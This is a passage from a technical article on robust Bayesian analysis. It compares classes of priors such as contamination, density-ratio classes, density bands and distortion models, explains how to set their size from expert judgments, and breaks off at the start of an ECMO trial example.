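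Moreno and colleagues also argue that an expert's opinion is usually less reliable in the tails than in the middle, so a single ε misdescribes the error. They let ε differ between intervals, and prove that it must be constant within each interval for every allowed contamination to preserve the stated probabilities. They suggest starting with values from 0.1 in the middle to 0.4 in the tails. With no contamination in the middle half and ε = 0.5 in the tails, the width at x = 1 falls to 0.09. This reading is near the middle of the base prior, and the large ε in the tails would matter much more for a reading far out in the tail.

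### Testing a point null hypothesis

Berger and Sellke's work on p-values shows what shape restrictions add to a conclusion that already holds without them. In their test of the null hypothesis θ = 0, let g be the distribution of the half of the prior probability that is not on the null. Berger and Sellke (1987), in *Testing a Point Null Hypothesis*, found the lowest posterior probability of the null for narrower classes of g as well:

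| Distributions allowed for g | p = 0.05 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.128 | 0.035 | 0.0044 |
| Symmetric about 0 | 0.227 | 0.068 | 0.0088 |
| Symmetric and unimodal about 0 | 0.290 | 0.109 | 0.018 |
| Normal with mean 0 | 0.321 | 0.133 | 0.0235 |

Symmetry nearly doubles the bound, because g can place only half its mass at the observed value of 1.96 and must place the other half at −1.96, where the likelihood is almost zero. Unimodality rules out these two point masses. By the mixture argument, the marginal likelihood is then maximized by a g that is uniform on (−w, w), and it reaches its maximum of 0.143 at w = 2.78. The likelihood of the null is 0.0584, so the bound is 0.0584/(0.0584 + 0.143) = 0.290. The paper's abstract rounds this up to "at least .30".

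Berger and Sellke defend symmetry and unimodality as requirements of objectivity rather than as an expert's beliefs about θ. They argue that a lopsided g, or one with a peak away from 0, would favor particular alternatives. Readers who reject this argument can still use the bound of 0.128, which does not depend on the shape assumptions. Adding those assumptions raises the bound to 0.290.

The assumption of a prior probability of 1/2 on a single value matters more. Casella and Berger (1987) (Roger Berger, not James) objected that this means "biasing the prior in favor of H0 as much as possible", as quoted in *p values overstate the evidence against the null* (2016). They studied one-sided tests, where the null is a whole half-line such as θ ≤ 0 and needs no lump of probability. In these tests, the lowest posterior probability can equal the p-value. For example, a reading of 1.96 gives a one-sided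 p-value of 0.025, and the posterior probability of θ ≤ 0 also approaches 0.025 as a uniform prior centered on 0 becomes very wide. The prior is symmetric and unimodal in both problems, so its shape cannot explain the gap that Berger and Sellke found.

They reply to the charge of bias by arguing that a point null often approximates a real hypothesis, that θ is very close to 0, and they show that a small interval around 0 can give exactly the same bound for symmetric priors. They also calculate how biased against the null a prior would have to be to bring the null's posterior probability down to 0.05 at p = 0.05. An analyst would have to give the null a prior probability of 0.15 and then choose the symmetric g least favorable to it. The disagreement is therefore about whether a value near 0 deserves special prior weight, which depends on the scientific problem.

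### Whether the shape is prior knowledge

Ruggeri lists symmetry and unimodality among the features that are easy to elicit. An expert who cannot draw a density can often say whether θ is more likely to lie between 1 and 2 than between 2 and 3, and a series of such comparisons supports the assumption that the density has a single peak. Assuming symmetry needs a stronger reason, such as a physical process that acts the same way in both directions.

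An expert's confidence in the shape of the base prior does not justify giving the contamination the same shape, because the share ε allows for the possibility that the expert's stated opinion is wrong. Requiring q to have its mode at 0 means assuming that the expert is right about the most probable value, even if wrong about everything else.

Suppose θ is the change in a component's electrical resistance, which is near 0 if the component is intact and near 4 if it has cracked. An engineer who forgot about cracks might state the base prior N(0, 2). The contamination that accounts for cracks has its own peak at 4, and all three shape restrictions exclude it. With q = N(4, 0.25) and ε = 0.1, the 95% interval at x = 3 has posterior probability 0.74. This is below the minimum of 0.789 for unimodal priors, although q is smooth and has an ordinary physical explanation.

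An analyst who imposes unimodality should therefore ask the expert whether a second mechanism could put θ somewhere else. If the expert can rule this out, the narrower range is justified. Otherwise, the range for arbitrary contamination is safer to report, and comparing it with the unimodal range shows how much of the apparent robustness depends on the shape assumption.

### Several unknown quantities

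"Falling away from the peak" has a single meaning when there is one unknown, but several when there are two or more. It can mean that the density falls along every straight line from the mode, that the density depends only on the distance from the mode and decreases with it, or that the density is a mixture of uniform distributions on rectangles centered on the mode. Bose works through several such definitions, which lead to different classes.

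The definition of unimodality in several dimensions can determine whether the restriction has any effect. If the density must only never increase along any line outward from the mode, q can be uniform on a very thin cone that points from the mode toward the best-fitting value. In ten dimensions, half of the cone's volume lies in the outermost 7% of its length, so most of the contamination lies near a single point, much as in the arbitrary class. If the density must depend only on distance from the mode, q has to spread its mass over all directions, and very little of it can lie near the best-fitting value.

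Berger and Sellke report the same contrast for their tests. The bound over all distributions becomes very small as the number of unknowns increases, while the bounds for spherically symmetric distributions are comparable with the one-dimensional bounds or larger. But spherical symmetry is a demanding assumption for unknowns such as a temperature and a failure rate, because it depends on the units chosen for each.

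Bose (1994), in *Bayesian Robustness with Mixture Classes of Priors*, builds classes from mixtures of uniform distributions on sets of various shapes, which keeps the search for the extremes manageable. The analyst must still choose the sets. Bose writes in the thesis that the main difficulty is translating prior information into a suitable mixture class, and suggests that analysts could start from a range for the thickness of the tails.

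## Density-ratio classes and bands

Restrictions on shape and quantiles control the spikes in a contaminated prior only indirectly. Bounding the density from above as well as below is a more direct remedy.

### Bounds that survive updating

DeRoberts and Hartigan started from two non-negative functions, a lower function L and an upper function U. The density-ratio class consists of every prior π for which some positive constant α satisfies

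L(θ) ≤ απ(θ) ≤ U(θ) for every θ.

Because α is free, the bounds restrict only the relative heights of the density at different values of θ. L and U can even have infinite total mass.

To update the class, multiply all three terms by the likelihood:

L(θ)f(x|θ) ≤ απ(θ)f(x|θ) ≤ U(θ)f(x|θ).

The middle term is proportional to the posterior density, so the posterior belongs to the density-ratio class with bounds L·f and U·f. If the likelihood f is positive everywhere, dividing by f reverses the step, so every distribution in the new class is the posterior of some prior in the old one. The analyst can therefore update the whole class by multiplying L and U by f, which leaves the ratio U/L at each θ unchanged.

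The simplest version sets L = π0 and U = kπ0, where the number k is the ratio bound. For any event A, απ(A) is then at most kπ0(A), while απ(not A) is at least π0(not A). Dividing one by the other removes α:

π(A)/π(not A) ≤ k × π0(A)/π0(not A).

Exchanging A and its complement gives a lower limit of 1/k times the base odds. No prior in the class can change the odds of any event by more than a factor of k. The bounds on the posterior also differ by a factor of k, so the same limit holds after the data. If the base posterior gives A probability P0, the posterior range is

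P0/(P0 + k(1 − P0)) to kP0/(kP0 + 1 − P0).

An event with a base posterior probability of 0.95 has a range of 0.905 to 0.974 for k = 2, and 0.655 to 0.995 for k = 10. In the normal example, these ranges apply to the 95% interval at every reading, whereas under arbitrary contamination the lower bound fell steeply as the reading became more surprising. The fixed factor also prevents dilation in the density-ratio class, in which an event's range widens whatever the outcome of an observation.

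The drawback is that the range does not reveal conflict between the prior and the data. After a reading of 10, the Cauchy prior that fitted Berger's expert gives the interval (5.07, 8.27) a posterior probability of about 0.06, far below the lower bound of 0.655. The Cauchy prior lies outside the class because the ratio of its density to a normal density grows without limit in the tails. A class built on a normal base prior contains no other normal distribution, however large k is, because the ratio of two different normal densities tends to zero or infinity in at least one tail.

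That exclusion concerns only the far tails. A density that follows N(0.1, 2) between −10 and 10, and stays proportional to N(0, 2) outside that range, is in the class once k reaches 2.7. But the far tails determine the answer when a reading is surprising, so a narrow range at x = 10 depends on the base prior's tails being right to within a factor of k. Lavine makes the same criticism of bounds proportional to the base prior, and says that analysts often want L to have thinner tails than π0 and U to have heavier ones.

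### The highest posterior expectation

Let φ(θ) be a quantity of interest other than an event, such as θ itself. Under an unnormalized prior density p between L and U, its posterior expectation is ∫φfp dθ / ∫fp dθ. This ratio is awkward to maximize directly because p appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

Comparing the ratio with a trial value q removes the difficulty. The expectation exceeds q exactly when ∫(φ − q)fp dθ is positive. To make this integral as large as possible, set p equal to U wherever φ is above q and equal to L wherever φ is below q. The largest possible value is

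H(q) = ∫(φ − q)⁺ f U dθ − ∫(φ − q)⁻ f L dθ,

where (φ − q)⁺ is the amount by which φ exceeds q, or zero if it does not, and (φ − q)⁻ is the amount by which φ falls short of q. If H(q) is positive, some prior in the class gives an expectation above q. If it is negative, none does. The highest expectation is therefore the value of q that solves

∫(φ − q)⁺ f U dθ = ∫(φ − q)⁻ f L dθ.

Swapping L and U gives the equation for the lowest expectation. If φ equals 1 on an event A and 0 elsewhere, the solution is the probability formula derived from the odds.

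H(q) falls as q rises, so bisection finds the solution: start with an interval that contains it, test the midpoint, and keep the half in which H changes sign. Take the posterior mean at x = 3 with k = 10. The base posterior N(2, 2/3) can stand in for f·L, because a constant factor common to both sides cancels. Starting from the interval between 2 and 4, the first three steps are:

| Trial value q | Left side | Right side | Next interval |
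|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.435 | 1.044 | 2 to 3 |
| 2.5 | 1.350 | 0.635 | 2.5 to 3 |
| 2.75 | 0.793 | 0.829 | 2.5 to 2.75 |

Ten more steps narrow the interval around 2.736 to less than 0.0003. By symmetry, the lowest posterior mean is 1.264. At x = 10, the range is 5.93 to 7.40, the same width as at x = 3. Unlike the range for arbitrary contamination, it does not contain the Cauchy answer of 9.80.

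In this example, the endpoints lie 0.90 posterior standard deviations from the base posterior mean. DeRoberts and Hartigan proved more generally that, for large samples, the posterior expectation of a quantity ranges over approximately b ± ασ, where b and σ are its posterior mean and standard deviation when U is the prior. The constant α (not the scaling constant in the definition of the class) depends only on how L compares with U. For a normal posterior, it is 0.28 when k = 2 and 0.90 when k = 10.

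The range therefore shrinks to a point as data accumulate, but only as fast as the posterior standard deviation. After 100 readings, with k = 10, both the standard deviation and the half-width of the range are about 0.1. The extreme priors in the density-ratio class lose their influence more slowly than a smooth change to the prior would, because each has a jump at the solution q, which always lies within about one standard deviation of the base posterior mean.

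The objection that critics raised against point masses also applies to these jumps. At x = 3, the prior with the highest posterior mean has a density that jumps tenfold at θ = 2.736, and few experts would hold such a prior. The position of the jump also depends on the reading, as it did for the worst point mass. Requiring the prior to be unimodal around zero would rule out an upward jump at that point. Bose studied density-ratio classes combined with shape constraints.

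Since L and U can have infinite mass, the method also works with very little prior information. Suppose L(θ) = 1 and U(θ) = 10 over the whole line, so that no value of θ has more than ten times the prior density of any other. For an observation X ~ N(θ, 1), the posterior mean then ranges from x − 0.90 to x + 0.90. Here L must be positive to keep this range finite. Lavine considers the class with L = 0 and a constant U, where a prior can put all its mass on values of θ above any chosen number, so the predicted mean of the next observation has no upper limit.

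### Density bands

A density band uses the same kind of bounds without the free constant. It consists of all probability distributions whose density π satisfies L(θ) ≤ π(θ) ≤ U(θ), where L has total mass below one and U above one. A prior can rise above the base density in one place only if it falls below it somewhere else.

This changes the solution. In the density-ratio class, the analyst can raise the density to U everywhere that φ exceeds q and rescale afterwards. Under a density band, there is a limited amount of prior mass to distribute, so it should go where it has the most effect. Lavine's threshold theorem of 1987 shows where that is. For a trial value q, define

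h(θ) = (φ(θ) − q) f(x|θ).

This is the effect of a unit of prior mass at θ on the comparison with q. The analyst sets the prior equal to U where h(θ) is above a threshold z and equal to L where it is below, then adjusts z until the total mass is one, using a density between L and U where h(θ) equals z if necessary. If the posterior expectation under this prior is at least q, the maximum over the band is also at least q. Otherwise q is above the maximum.

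Switching from this prior to any other in the band can only move mass from places where h is at least z to places where h is at most z, so the integral of h cannot increase. Lavine compares the argument to a seesaw pivoted at q, where the effect of a weight depends on its distance from the pivot and its size, which is the prior mass times the likelihood. For the density-ratio class, the threshold is always zero because mass can be added in one place without being taken from another.

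The algorithm uses two nested bisections, an outer one for q and an inner one for z. Lavine applied it to the chance of success θ in a series of independent trials, with a uniform base prior, L = bπ0 and U = π0/b. A smaller b makes the band wider. Lavine's highest predicted chances of success on the next trial include:

| Data | b = 1 | b = 0.5 | b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trials | 0.500 | 0.669 | 0.912 |
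| 10 failures, no successes | 0.087 | 0.133 | 0.242 |
| 5 failures, 5 successes | 0.504 | 0.580 | 0.718 |
| 10 failures, 10 successes | 0.504 | 0.560 | 0.670 |

When b = 1, the band contains only the uniform prior, so ordinary Bayesian analysis gives the exact answers. After 10 failures, the exact posterior mean is 1/12, or 0.083, while Lavine's value is 0.087. Lavine's values for b = 1 are up to 0.005 too high because the algorithm stops when its interval for the answer is shorter than a preset tolerance. Direct calculation for the 10 failures gives 0.129 at b = 0.5 and 0.240 at b = 0.1, so these errors do not affect the pattern.

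The prior that gives the value for b = 0.5 has density 2 between about 0.13 and 0.47, and density 0.5 everywhere else. Ten straight failures would be very unlikely if θ were above 0.47, so this prior puts little mass there, even though those values predict success most strongly. The density-ratio class with the same L and U has k = 4, and its extreme prior raises the density everywhere above 0.130. After rescaling, that prior has a density of only 0.28 below 0.130, which is less than the band's lower bound of 0.5.

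The extra requirement hardly matters here, since the highest prediction from the density-ratio class is 0.130. With b = 0.1, the highest prediction is 0.271 for the density-ratio class and 0.240 for the band. A density band lies inside the density-ratio class with the same bounds, so its range is never wider. However, the band does not keep its form under Bayes' theorem, because fixing the prior mass at one imposes a condition on the posterior that depends on the likelihood.

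Lavine also showed that every density band is an ε-contamination class with a restricted q. The total mass of L is 1 − ε, the rescaled L is the base prior, and U − L limits how much contamination can go to any one place. For b = 0.5, ε is 0.5 and the contamination's density is at most three times that of the base prior, so the contamination can't form a spike.

### Bounds for several unknowns

With two or more unknowns, an expert may find it easier to describe one first and then the others conditional on it. In one of Lavine's examples, a candidate received about 1,000 votes in a campus election, but neither the total number of votes n nor the candidate's share θ is known. The natural prior for θ given n is centered near 1,000/n. Lavine therefore puts one density band on n and another on θ for each n, and shows how to compute the resulting posterior ranges.

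Replacing these bounds with bounds on the joint distribution would lose information. Lavine shows this with two variables X and Y, each equal to 0 or 1. X is 0 with probability between 0.25 and 0.75, and Y is 0 with probability at most 0.25 if X = 0 and at least 0.75 if X = 1. The tightest bounds these conditions imply for the probabilities of the four joint outcomes also allow a distribution that gives 7/16 to X = 1, Y = 0 and 3/16 to each other outcome. Under that distribution, Y is 0 with probability 0.5 when X = 0, but the original conditions allow at most 0.25.

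The amount of computation depends on the same choice. Cozman (2013), in *Robustness analysis of Bayesian networks with local convex sets of distributions*, considers networks of many variables in which the distribution of each depends on only a few others. If the analyst puts one contamination, density-ratio, density-band or total-variation class on the joint distribution of the whole network, finding the bounds has the same computational complexity as an ordinary Bayesian calculation. If the analyst puts separate classes on individual variables, each additional class multiplies the number of combinations to check. This is still practical for small problems. In a car-repair network of 17 variables, two of them with imprecise probabilities, the probability that the battery has good power when the car fails to start lies between 0.704 and 0.730.

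### Distribution bands and total variation

Experts who think in quantiles may prefer to bound cumulative probabilities. A distribution band contains every distribution whose cumulative distribution function (CDF) F lies between two given curves. Ruggeri includes the band F0(θ) − ε ≤ F(θ) ≤ F0(θ) + ε, where F0 is the CDF of the base prior. *New Classes of Priors* credits Basu and DasGupta (1995) with the general class.

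A point mass of size w makes the distribution function F jump by w. The jump fits inside the band wherever the lower and upper curves are at least w apart vertically, so a band of ±0.1 allows a point mass of up to 0.2 near the center of the base prior. A density band with a finite ceiling excludes every point mass, because a positive probability at a single point would require an infinite density. Limits on F control how much probability lies below each value but only weakly constrain how that probability is arranged locally.

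A total-variation neighborhood is more restrictive than a distribution band of the same width. It contains every distribution that gives each event, not only events of the form "θ is at most t", a probability within ε of its probability under the base prior. The analyst can form such a distribution by moving up to ε of the base prior's probability from any region to anywhere else, including a single point. In a contaminated prior, the share ε is removed proportionally from the whole base prior. The arbitrary contamination class is therefore part of the total-variation neighborhood with the same ε, which is part of the distribution band of width ±ε.

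The classes give these posterior ranges for the 95% interval in the normal example:

| Class of priors | x = 1 | x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary contamination, ε = 0.1 | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.55 to 0.97 |
| Total variation, ε = 0.1 | 0.84 to 0.99 | 0.34 to 0.99 |
| Distribution band, F0 ± 0.1 | 0.71 to 1.00 | 0.14 to 1.00 |
| Density ratio, k = 10 | 0.66 to 0.99 | 0.66 to 0.99 |

At x = 3, the lowest value over the distribution band comes from a prior with no probability between 1.16 and 3.60 and a point mass of about 0.105 just above 3.60. The base prior puts a fifth of its probability in that interval. The total-variation neighborhood allows a similar rearrangement that removes only half as much probability from the interval.

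Wider neighborhoods have the advantage of containing every distribution close enough to the base prior. Changing N(0, 2) to N(0, 1.99) alters no event's probability by more than about 0.001, so a total-variation neighborhood with ε = 0.002 includes the new prior. The contamination class excludes it for every ε below 1, and the density-ratio class excludes it for every k, because its tails are slightly too thin. *New Classes of Priors* makes the general point that the classes statisticians call neighborhoods are not always neighborhoods in the topological sense.

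### Rare events and events with probability zero

The following table shows the highest prior probability of an event E in each class, for three base probabilities. For the distribution band, E is a short interval near the center of the base prior, except in the last column, where it is a single point near the center.

| Class of priors | π0(E) = 0.01 | π0(E) = 0.000001 | π0(E) = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
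| Arbitrary contamination, ε = 0.1 | 0.109 | 0.100 | 0.1 |
| Total variation, ε = 0.1 | 0.110 | 0.100 | 0.1 |
| Distribution band, F0 ± 0.1 | 0.210 | 0.200 | 0.2 |
| Density band, π0/10 to 10π0 | 0.100 | 0.00001 | 0 |
| Density ratio, k = 10 | 0.092 | 0.00001 | 0 |

If an event E has a base probability of 0.01, a contamination of 0.1 and a ratio bound of 10 give similar upper probabilities for E. If the base probability is one in a million, the upper probability is 10,000 times as high under contamination as under the ratio bound. Suppose the data are then 100 times as probable when E is true as when it is false. The upper posterior probability of E is 0.92 under contamination and 0.001 under the ratio bound.

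Ruggeri makes a similar comparison for an event E with base probability ε/10 and includes two neighborhoods that limit changes in proportion to the base probability. In the first, the probability of any event A can differ from π0(A) by at most ε times the smaller of π0(A) and π0(not A). In the second, it can differ by at most π0(A)π0(not A). With ε = 0.1, the upper probability of E is 0.011 in the first neighborhood and 0.020 in the second, compared with 0.109 under contamination.

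How far a small base probability should be allowed to rise depends on where it comes from. If an expert uses long records to put the probability of failure at one in a million, raising it to one in ten discards the records. A ratio bound that allows for an error of a factor of ten keeps most of that information. But if the number is just the tail area of a curve chosen for convenience, multiplying it by ten offers no protection. In the extreme case, the expert overlooks a possibility and gives it a base probability of zero, which neither a ratio bound nor any amount of data can raise.

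The example of the engineer who forgot about cracks shows how a ratio bound can fail in a less extreme case. If the prior gives the overlooked contamination N(4, 0.25) a share of 0.1, the ratio of its density to the base prior's ranges from 0.9 to about 28, so the class contains this prior only if k is at least 31. The lower bound on the posterior probability of the 95% interval then falls to 0.38 at every reading, including readings near zero that show no sign of a crack. An analyst who suspected a second mechanism could raise U only near θ = 4, but would need to know that location in advance.

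### Distortion models as a common framework

Researchers in imprecise probability have their own names for many of these classes. A distortion model is a set of distributions obtained by altering one distribution P0 by an amount δ. They call the density-ratio class with U = kL and k = 1/(1 − δ) the constant odds ratio model. The pari-mutuel model, which comes from horse betting, limits the probability of each event to 1 + δ times its probability under P0. It is the density band with L = 0 and U = (1 + δ)π0.

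Montes, Miranda and Destercke brought these models together in the two-part paper *Unifying neighbourhood and distortion models* (2020). A shorter account, Miranda, Montes and Destercke (2019), in *A Unifying Frame for Neighbourhood and Distortion Models*, shows that each model consists of all distributions P within "distance" δ of P0, once the distance is suitably defined. For contamination, the distance is the largest value of (P0(A) − P(A))/P0(A) over all events A. For the constant odds ratio model, it is the largest value of

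1 − P(A)P0(B)/(P(B)P0(A))

over all pairs of events A and B. Comparing each event only with its complement would define a larger class. For example, take three equally likely outcomes and k = 2. The distribution (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) changes the odds of every event by at most a factor of two, but it makes the first outcome 2.5 times as probable as the third, so it lies outside the density-ratio class.

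Montes (2023), in *Neighbourhood Models Induced by the Euclidean Distance and the Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, added two more measures of distance. The Euclidean distance is the ordinary geometric distance between two lists of probabilities, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between two distributions. For four equally likely outcomes and δ = 0.1, the probability of a single outcome has these ranges:

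| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler | 0.078 | 0.457 |
| Total variation | 0.150 | 0.350 |
| Euclidean | 0.163 | 0.337 |
| Contamination | 0.225 | 0.325 |
| Pari-mutuel | 0.175 | 0.275 |
| Constant odds ratio | 0.231 | 0.270 |

For small enough δ, the total-variation set always contains the contamination, pari-mutuel and constant odds ratio sets. The constant odds ratio set is the smallest of the four. This ranking is of limited use because δ has a different meaning in each model. A δ of 0.1 allows a tenth of the probability to go anywhere under contamination, but only an 11% change in odds under the constant odds ratio model. Allowing the odds to change by a factor of up to 10 in that model requires a δ of 0.9.

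Other properties do not depend on how the analyst matches the values of δ. Montes reports that conditioning on an event leaves the contamination, total-variation, pari-mutuel and constant odds ratio models in the same family, but not the Euclidean and Kullback-Leibler models. Conditioning can still make the contamination model much less precise, whereas it leaves a ratio bound unchanged. For example, if ε = 0.1 and the analyst learns that an event with base probability 0.1 occurred, the contamination share rises to 0.1/(0.09 + 0.1) = 0.53.

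The models also differ in how many extreme distributions they have, meaning members that are not mixtures of other members. With n possible outcomes, contamination has at most n, one for each outcome that could receive all the contaminating mass. The constant odds ratio model can have 2ⁿ − 2, because an extreme distribution may take the upper bound on any subset of outcomes except the empty set and the full set. For ten outcomes, the numbers are 10 and 1,022. Miranda and colleagues judged contamination the best model overall, but noted that the choice depends on which property matters. The large number matters less when computing a single posterior expectation, since the root equation finds it without listing the extreme distributions.

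Later work has extended the framework. Destercke, Montes and Miranda (2021), in *Processing Multiple Distortion Models*, study the effects of merging several distortion models or using them with several variables. Nieto-Barba, Montes and Miranda (2024), in *Distortions of imprecise probabilities*, start from a set of distributions instead of a single P0, which suits an expert who cannot settle on one base prior.

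*Nearly-Linear uncertainty measures* (2019) introduced the vertical barrier models, a family that bears directly on rare events. Their upper probability for any possible event A is bP0(A) + c, capped at one. The factor b allows for errors proportional to the base probability, and c adds a fixed amount even when the base probability is zero. Contamination has b = 1 − ε and c = ε, total variation has b = 1 and c = ε, and the pari-mutuel model has c = 0. In *Evaluating uncertainty with Vertical Barrier Models*, Miranda, Pelessoni and Vicig (2024) explain c as the price a seller of bets must charge to cover fixed costs, however improbable the event. They also show that the family does not include the constant odds ratio model.

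An analyst can use c to make a small allowance for overlooked possibilities and b to make a larger one for errors in stated probabilities. With b = 2 and c = 0.001, an event with base probability 0.01 has an upper probability of 0.021, and an event with base probability zero can reach 0.001. But a large b is too loose for events of moderate probability. With the same b and c, an event with base probability one half can have any probability from 0 to 1, whereas a ratio bound of 2 keeps it between one third and two thirds.

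## Setting the size from what an expert can state

To get an answer from any of these classes, the analyst must choose a number, such as ε for contamination or k for a ratio bound. This number is usually read as a description of the expert. Berger and Berliner treat ε as how much error the analyst considers possible in the base prior, and Pericchi calls it the "assessed amount of error".

Published values for the size of a class are often not based on an expert's assessment. Moreno and colleagues explain why ε should be larger in the tails than in the middle, but they give no reason for their starting values of 0.1 and 0.4, or for the 0.2 in their main example. Lavine avoids choosing a single value by tabulating results for a series of bounds.

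One possible rationale for setting ε to 0.1 is that it covers an expert whose normal prior has the right quartiles but slightly too thin tails. Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi (2009), in *A Case for Robust Bayesian Priors with Applications to Clinical Trials*, find it hard to imagine anyone claiming that their belief follows a normal distribution and not a Student-t distribution with six degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with somewhat heavier tails. If the two curves have the same median and quartiles, the Student-t density never falls below 90.2% of the normal density, so a contamination class around the normal prior contains it once ε reaches 0.098. With three degrees of freedom, the required ε is 0.18, well below the 0.42 for the Cauchy prior.

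### From a misjudged probability to a size

Experts can more easily say how far off a stated probability might be. Suppose the expert gives an event probability p, and its proper value might be r. Every contaminated prior keeps at least a share 1 − ε of the base probability of every event. If r is below p, the class must therefore satisfy (1 − ε)p ≤ r, which gives

ε ≥ (p − r)/p.

If r is above p, the complement has lost probability, falling from 1 − p to 1 − r. The same rule applied to the complement gives

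ε ≥ (r − p)/(1 − p).

For a ratio bound, the odds of the event change from p/(1 − p) to r/(1 − r), and k must be at least the ratio of the larger odds to the smaller.

| Stated probability | Proper probability | Smallest ε | Smallest k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.133 | 1.6 |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 1.9 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 or 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.010 | 2.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.50 | 2.0 |

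An error of 0.10 in a stated probability of 0.25 thus requires three times as much contamination downward as upward. Contamination removes the same fraction from every part of the base prior before adding anything back. Lowering 0.25 to 0.15 therefore requires removing 40% of the event's probability, and hence 40% of everything else's. Raising 0.25 to 0.35 requires taking only 0.10 from the complement's 0.75, which is 13%. The asymmetry reverses for stated probabilities above one half.

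This can be awkward for rare events. An expert who thinks a 1% risk might be 0.5% needs ε = 0.5, which also allows a risk as high as 50.5%. Under the ratio bound, halving and doubling a small probability count almost the same. A total-variation neighborhood only needs to be as large as the error itself, which is 0.10 in both of the first two rows.

The rule can also be used in reverse, to find what a conventional ε commits the expert to. With ε = 0.1, a stated probability of 0.25 can range from 0.225 to 0.325. An expert who would not rule out 0.20 therefore needs a larger ε, but probably does not realize this.

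These sizes are minimums. Several errors at once can require a larger k than any one of them. Suppose the probabilities below, between and above the quartiles should have been 0.35, 0.50 and 0.15. The first is 40% above the stated 0.25 and the last is 40% below it, so k must be at least 1.4/0.6, or about 2.3. The required ε is still 0.40, because it depends only on the largest proportional decrease. Even when every stated probability is right, the curve drawn through them can be wrong, as with the normal and Cauchy priors that share the same quartiles.

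The conversion also does not determine the form of the class, which can matter more than its size. In the normal example, the base prior N(0, 2) gives θ > 0.954 a probability of 0.25. Suppose the expert concedes that this might be 0.15. After a reading of 3, the lower bound on the posterior probability of the 95% interval is 0.18 under arbitrary contamination with ε = 0.40, 0.34 under total variation with ε = 0.10, and 0.91 under the matching ratio bound. To choose among these, the analyst has to ask what kind of mistake the expert might have made. Contamination is appropriate if the expert might have overlooked a possibility, and a ratio bound is appropriate if the expert might have misjudged the relative weight of possibilities already considered.

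### More room for error in the tails

Setting the size with a single number assumes that every region of the prior is equally reliable. Density-ratio classes can avoid this assumption by using bounds L and U with different shapes, but few experts can state such bounds directly. Pericchi and Walley (1991) proposed deriving both bounds from one assessment. L is the prior that the expert assessed, and U is a noninformative prior (one designed to favor no value), scaled to touch L at L's highest point.

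For the base prior N(0, 2), U is a horizontal line at height 0.282, and the ratio U/L is exp(θ²/4), which is 1 at θ = 0, 2.7 at θ = 2, 9.5 at θ = 3 and about 70 billion at θ = 10. Using this class therefore means trusting the expert near the peak and hardly at all in the far tails. The class contains every normal prior centered at zero with a variance of 2 or more. It also contains the prior for the engineer who forgot about cracks, with a second peak at 4, if that peak has at most about a quarter of the probability. The analyst can use the class without knowing where the second peak might be.

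The posterior probability of the 95% interval ranges from 0.84 to 0.96 at x = 1, from 0.38 to 0.99 at x = 3, and from practically 0 to practically 1 at x = 10. With this class, unlike with a constant ratio bound, the range widens as the conflict between the prior and the data grows.

This construction removes the need to choose k, but it makes a strong assumption about the direction of the expert's error. The probability between the stated quartiles, which the expert put at 0.50, can fall to zero but cannot rise above 0.52. The class excludes N(0, 1) and any Cauchy prior centered at zero whose quartiles are less than 2 from the center. It therefore suits an expert who may have been overconfident, but makes almost no allowance for one who was too cautious.

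Moreno and colleagues instead let ε vary with θ, and they require every contamination q to preserve the probabilities that the expert has stated for the intervals. Without that condition, the mixture might not be a probability distribution. For example, let ε(θ) be 0 between the quartiles of the base prior and 0.5 outside them, and let q put all its mass between those quartiles. The base prior loses a quarter of its mass, q adds nothing where ε(θ) is 0, and the total is 0.75. If q must have the same quartiles as the base prior, it adds back exactly the 0.25 that was lost.

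Here the stated probabilities are treated as exact, so ε(θ) measures only doubt about how the probability is spread within each interval. The conversion rule still applies if the expert answers questions about conditional probabilities. Given that θ exceeds 0.954, the base prior puts the probability that it also exceeds 2 at 0.315. If the expert thinks this probability could be as low as 0.20, ε in the upper tail must be at least 1 − 0.20/0.315, or about 0.36. This is close to the 0.4 that Moreno and colleagues recommend, and it comes from a question an expert can answer.

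### Enlarging the class until the conclusion changes

An analyst who cannot settle on a size can work backward from a conclusion, for example that an event A has a posterior probability of at least c. The analyst enlarges the class until the conclusion fails for some prior in it, then reports the size at which this happens. Carlin and Sargent, in *Robust Bayesian approaches for clinical trial monitoring*, likewise start from a decision and look for the priors that lead to it. Readers of the analysis can then judge whether those priors are believable.

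For arbitrary contamination, setting Huber's lower bound equal to c gives the critical size directly:

ε/(1 − ε) = m0(P0 − c)/(cM),

where P0 is the base posterior probability of A, m0 is the marginal likelihood under the base prior, and M is the highest likelihood outside A. For a ratio bound, the critical k is the base posterior odds of A divided by the odds c/(1 − c).

Suppose the decision requires the 95% interval in the normal example to have a posterior probability of at least 0.8. The critical ε is 0.17 at x = 1 and 0.028 at x = 3, and the critical k is 4.75 at both readings. These numbers mean little to an expert until the conversion rule turns them back into probabilities. At x = 1, the conclusion holds as long as the correct value of the probability stated as 0.25 is between 0.21 and 0.38 and the rest of the prior is no further off. At x = 3, the correct value would have to be between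 0.243 and 0.271. Hardly anyone can state a probability that precisely, so the conclusion at x = 3 is not robust to the kind of error that contamination represents.

When the bounds of a density band are hard to fix in advance, Lavine similarly recommends examining the range as a function of L and U. Suppose the band runs from bπ0 to π0/b around a uniform prior π0, and a decision changes if the predicted chance of success exceeds 0.55. After 5 successes and 5 failures, Lavine's highest prediction is 0.543 at b = 0.7 and 0.560 at b = 0.6. After 10 of each, it is 0.546 at b = 0.6 and 0.560 at b = 0.5. With twice the data, the decision stays the same even if the prior density is off by a factor of about 1.7, rather than 1.4.

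### A trial of a treatment for newborns

The reverse procedure suits clinical trials, because a monitoring committee must decide whether to stop the trial and its members may hold different priors. In the 1980s, doctors in Boston tested extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, on newborns with severe lung failure. They assigned infants to ECMO or conventional therapy at random in the first stage and gave all infants in the second stage the same therapy. In the first stage, 6 of the 10 infants on conventional therapy and all 9 on ECMO survived. Of 13 earlier patients on conventional therapy, 2 had survived.

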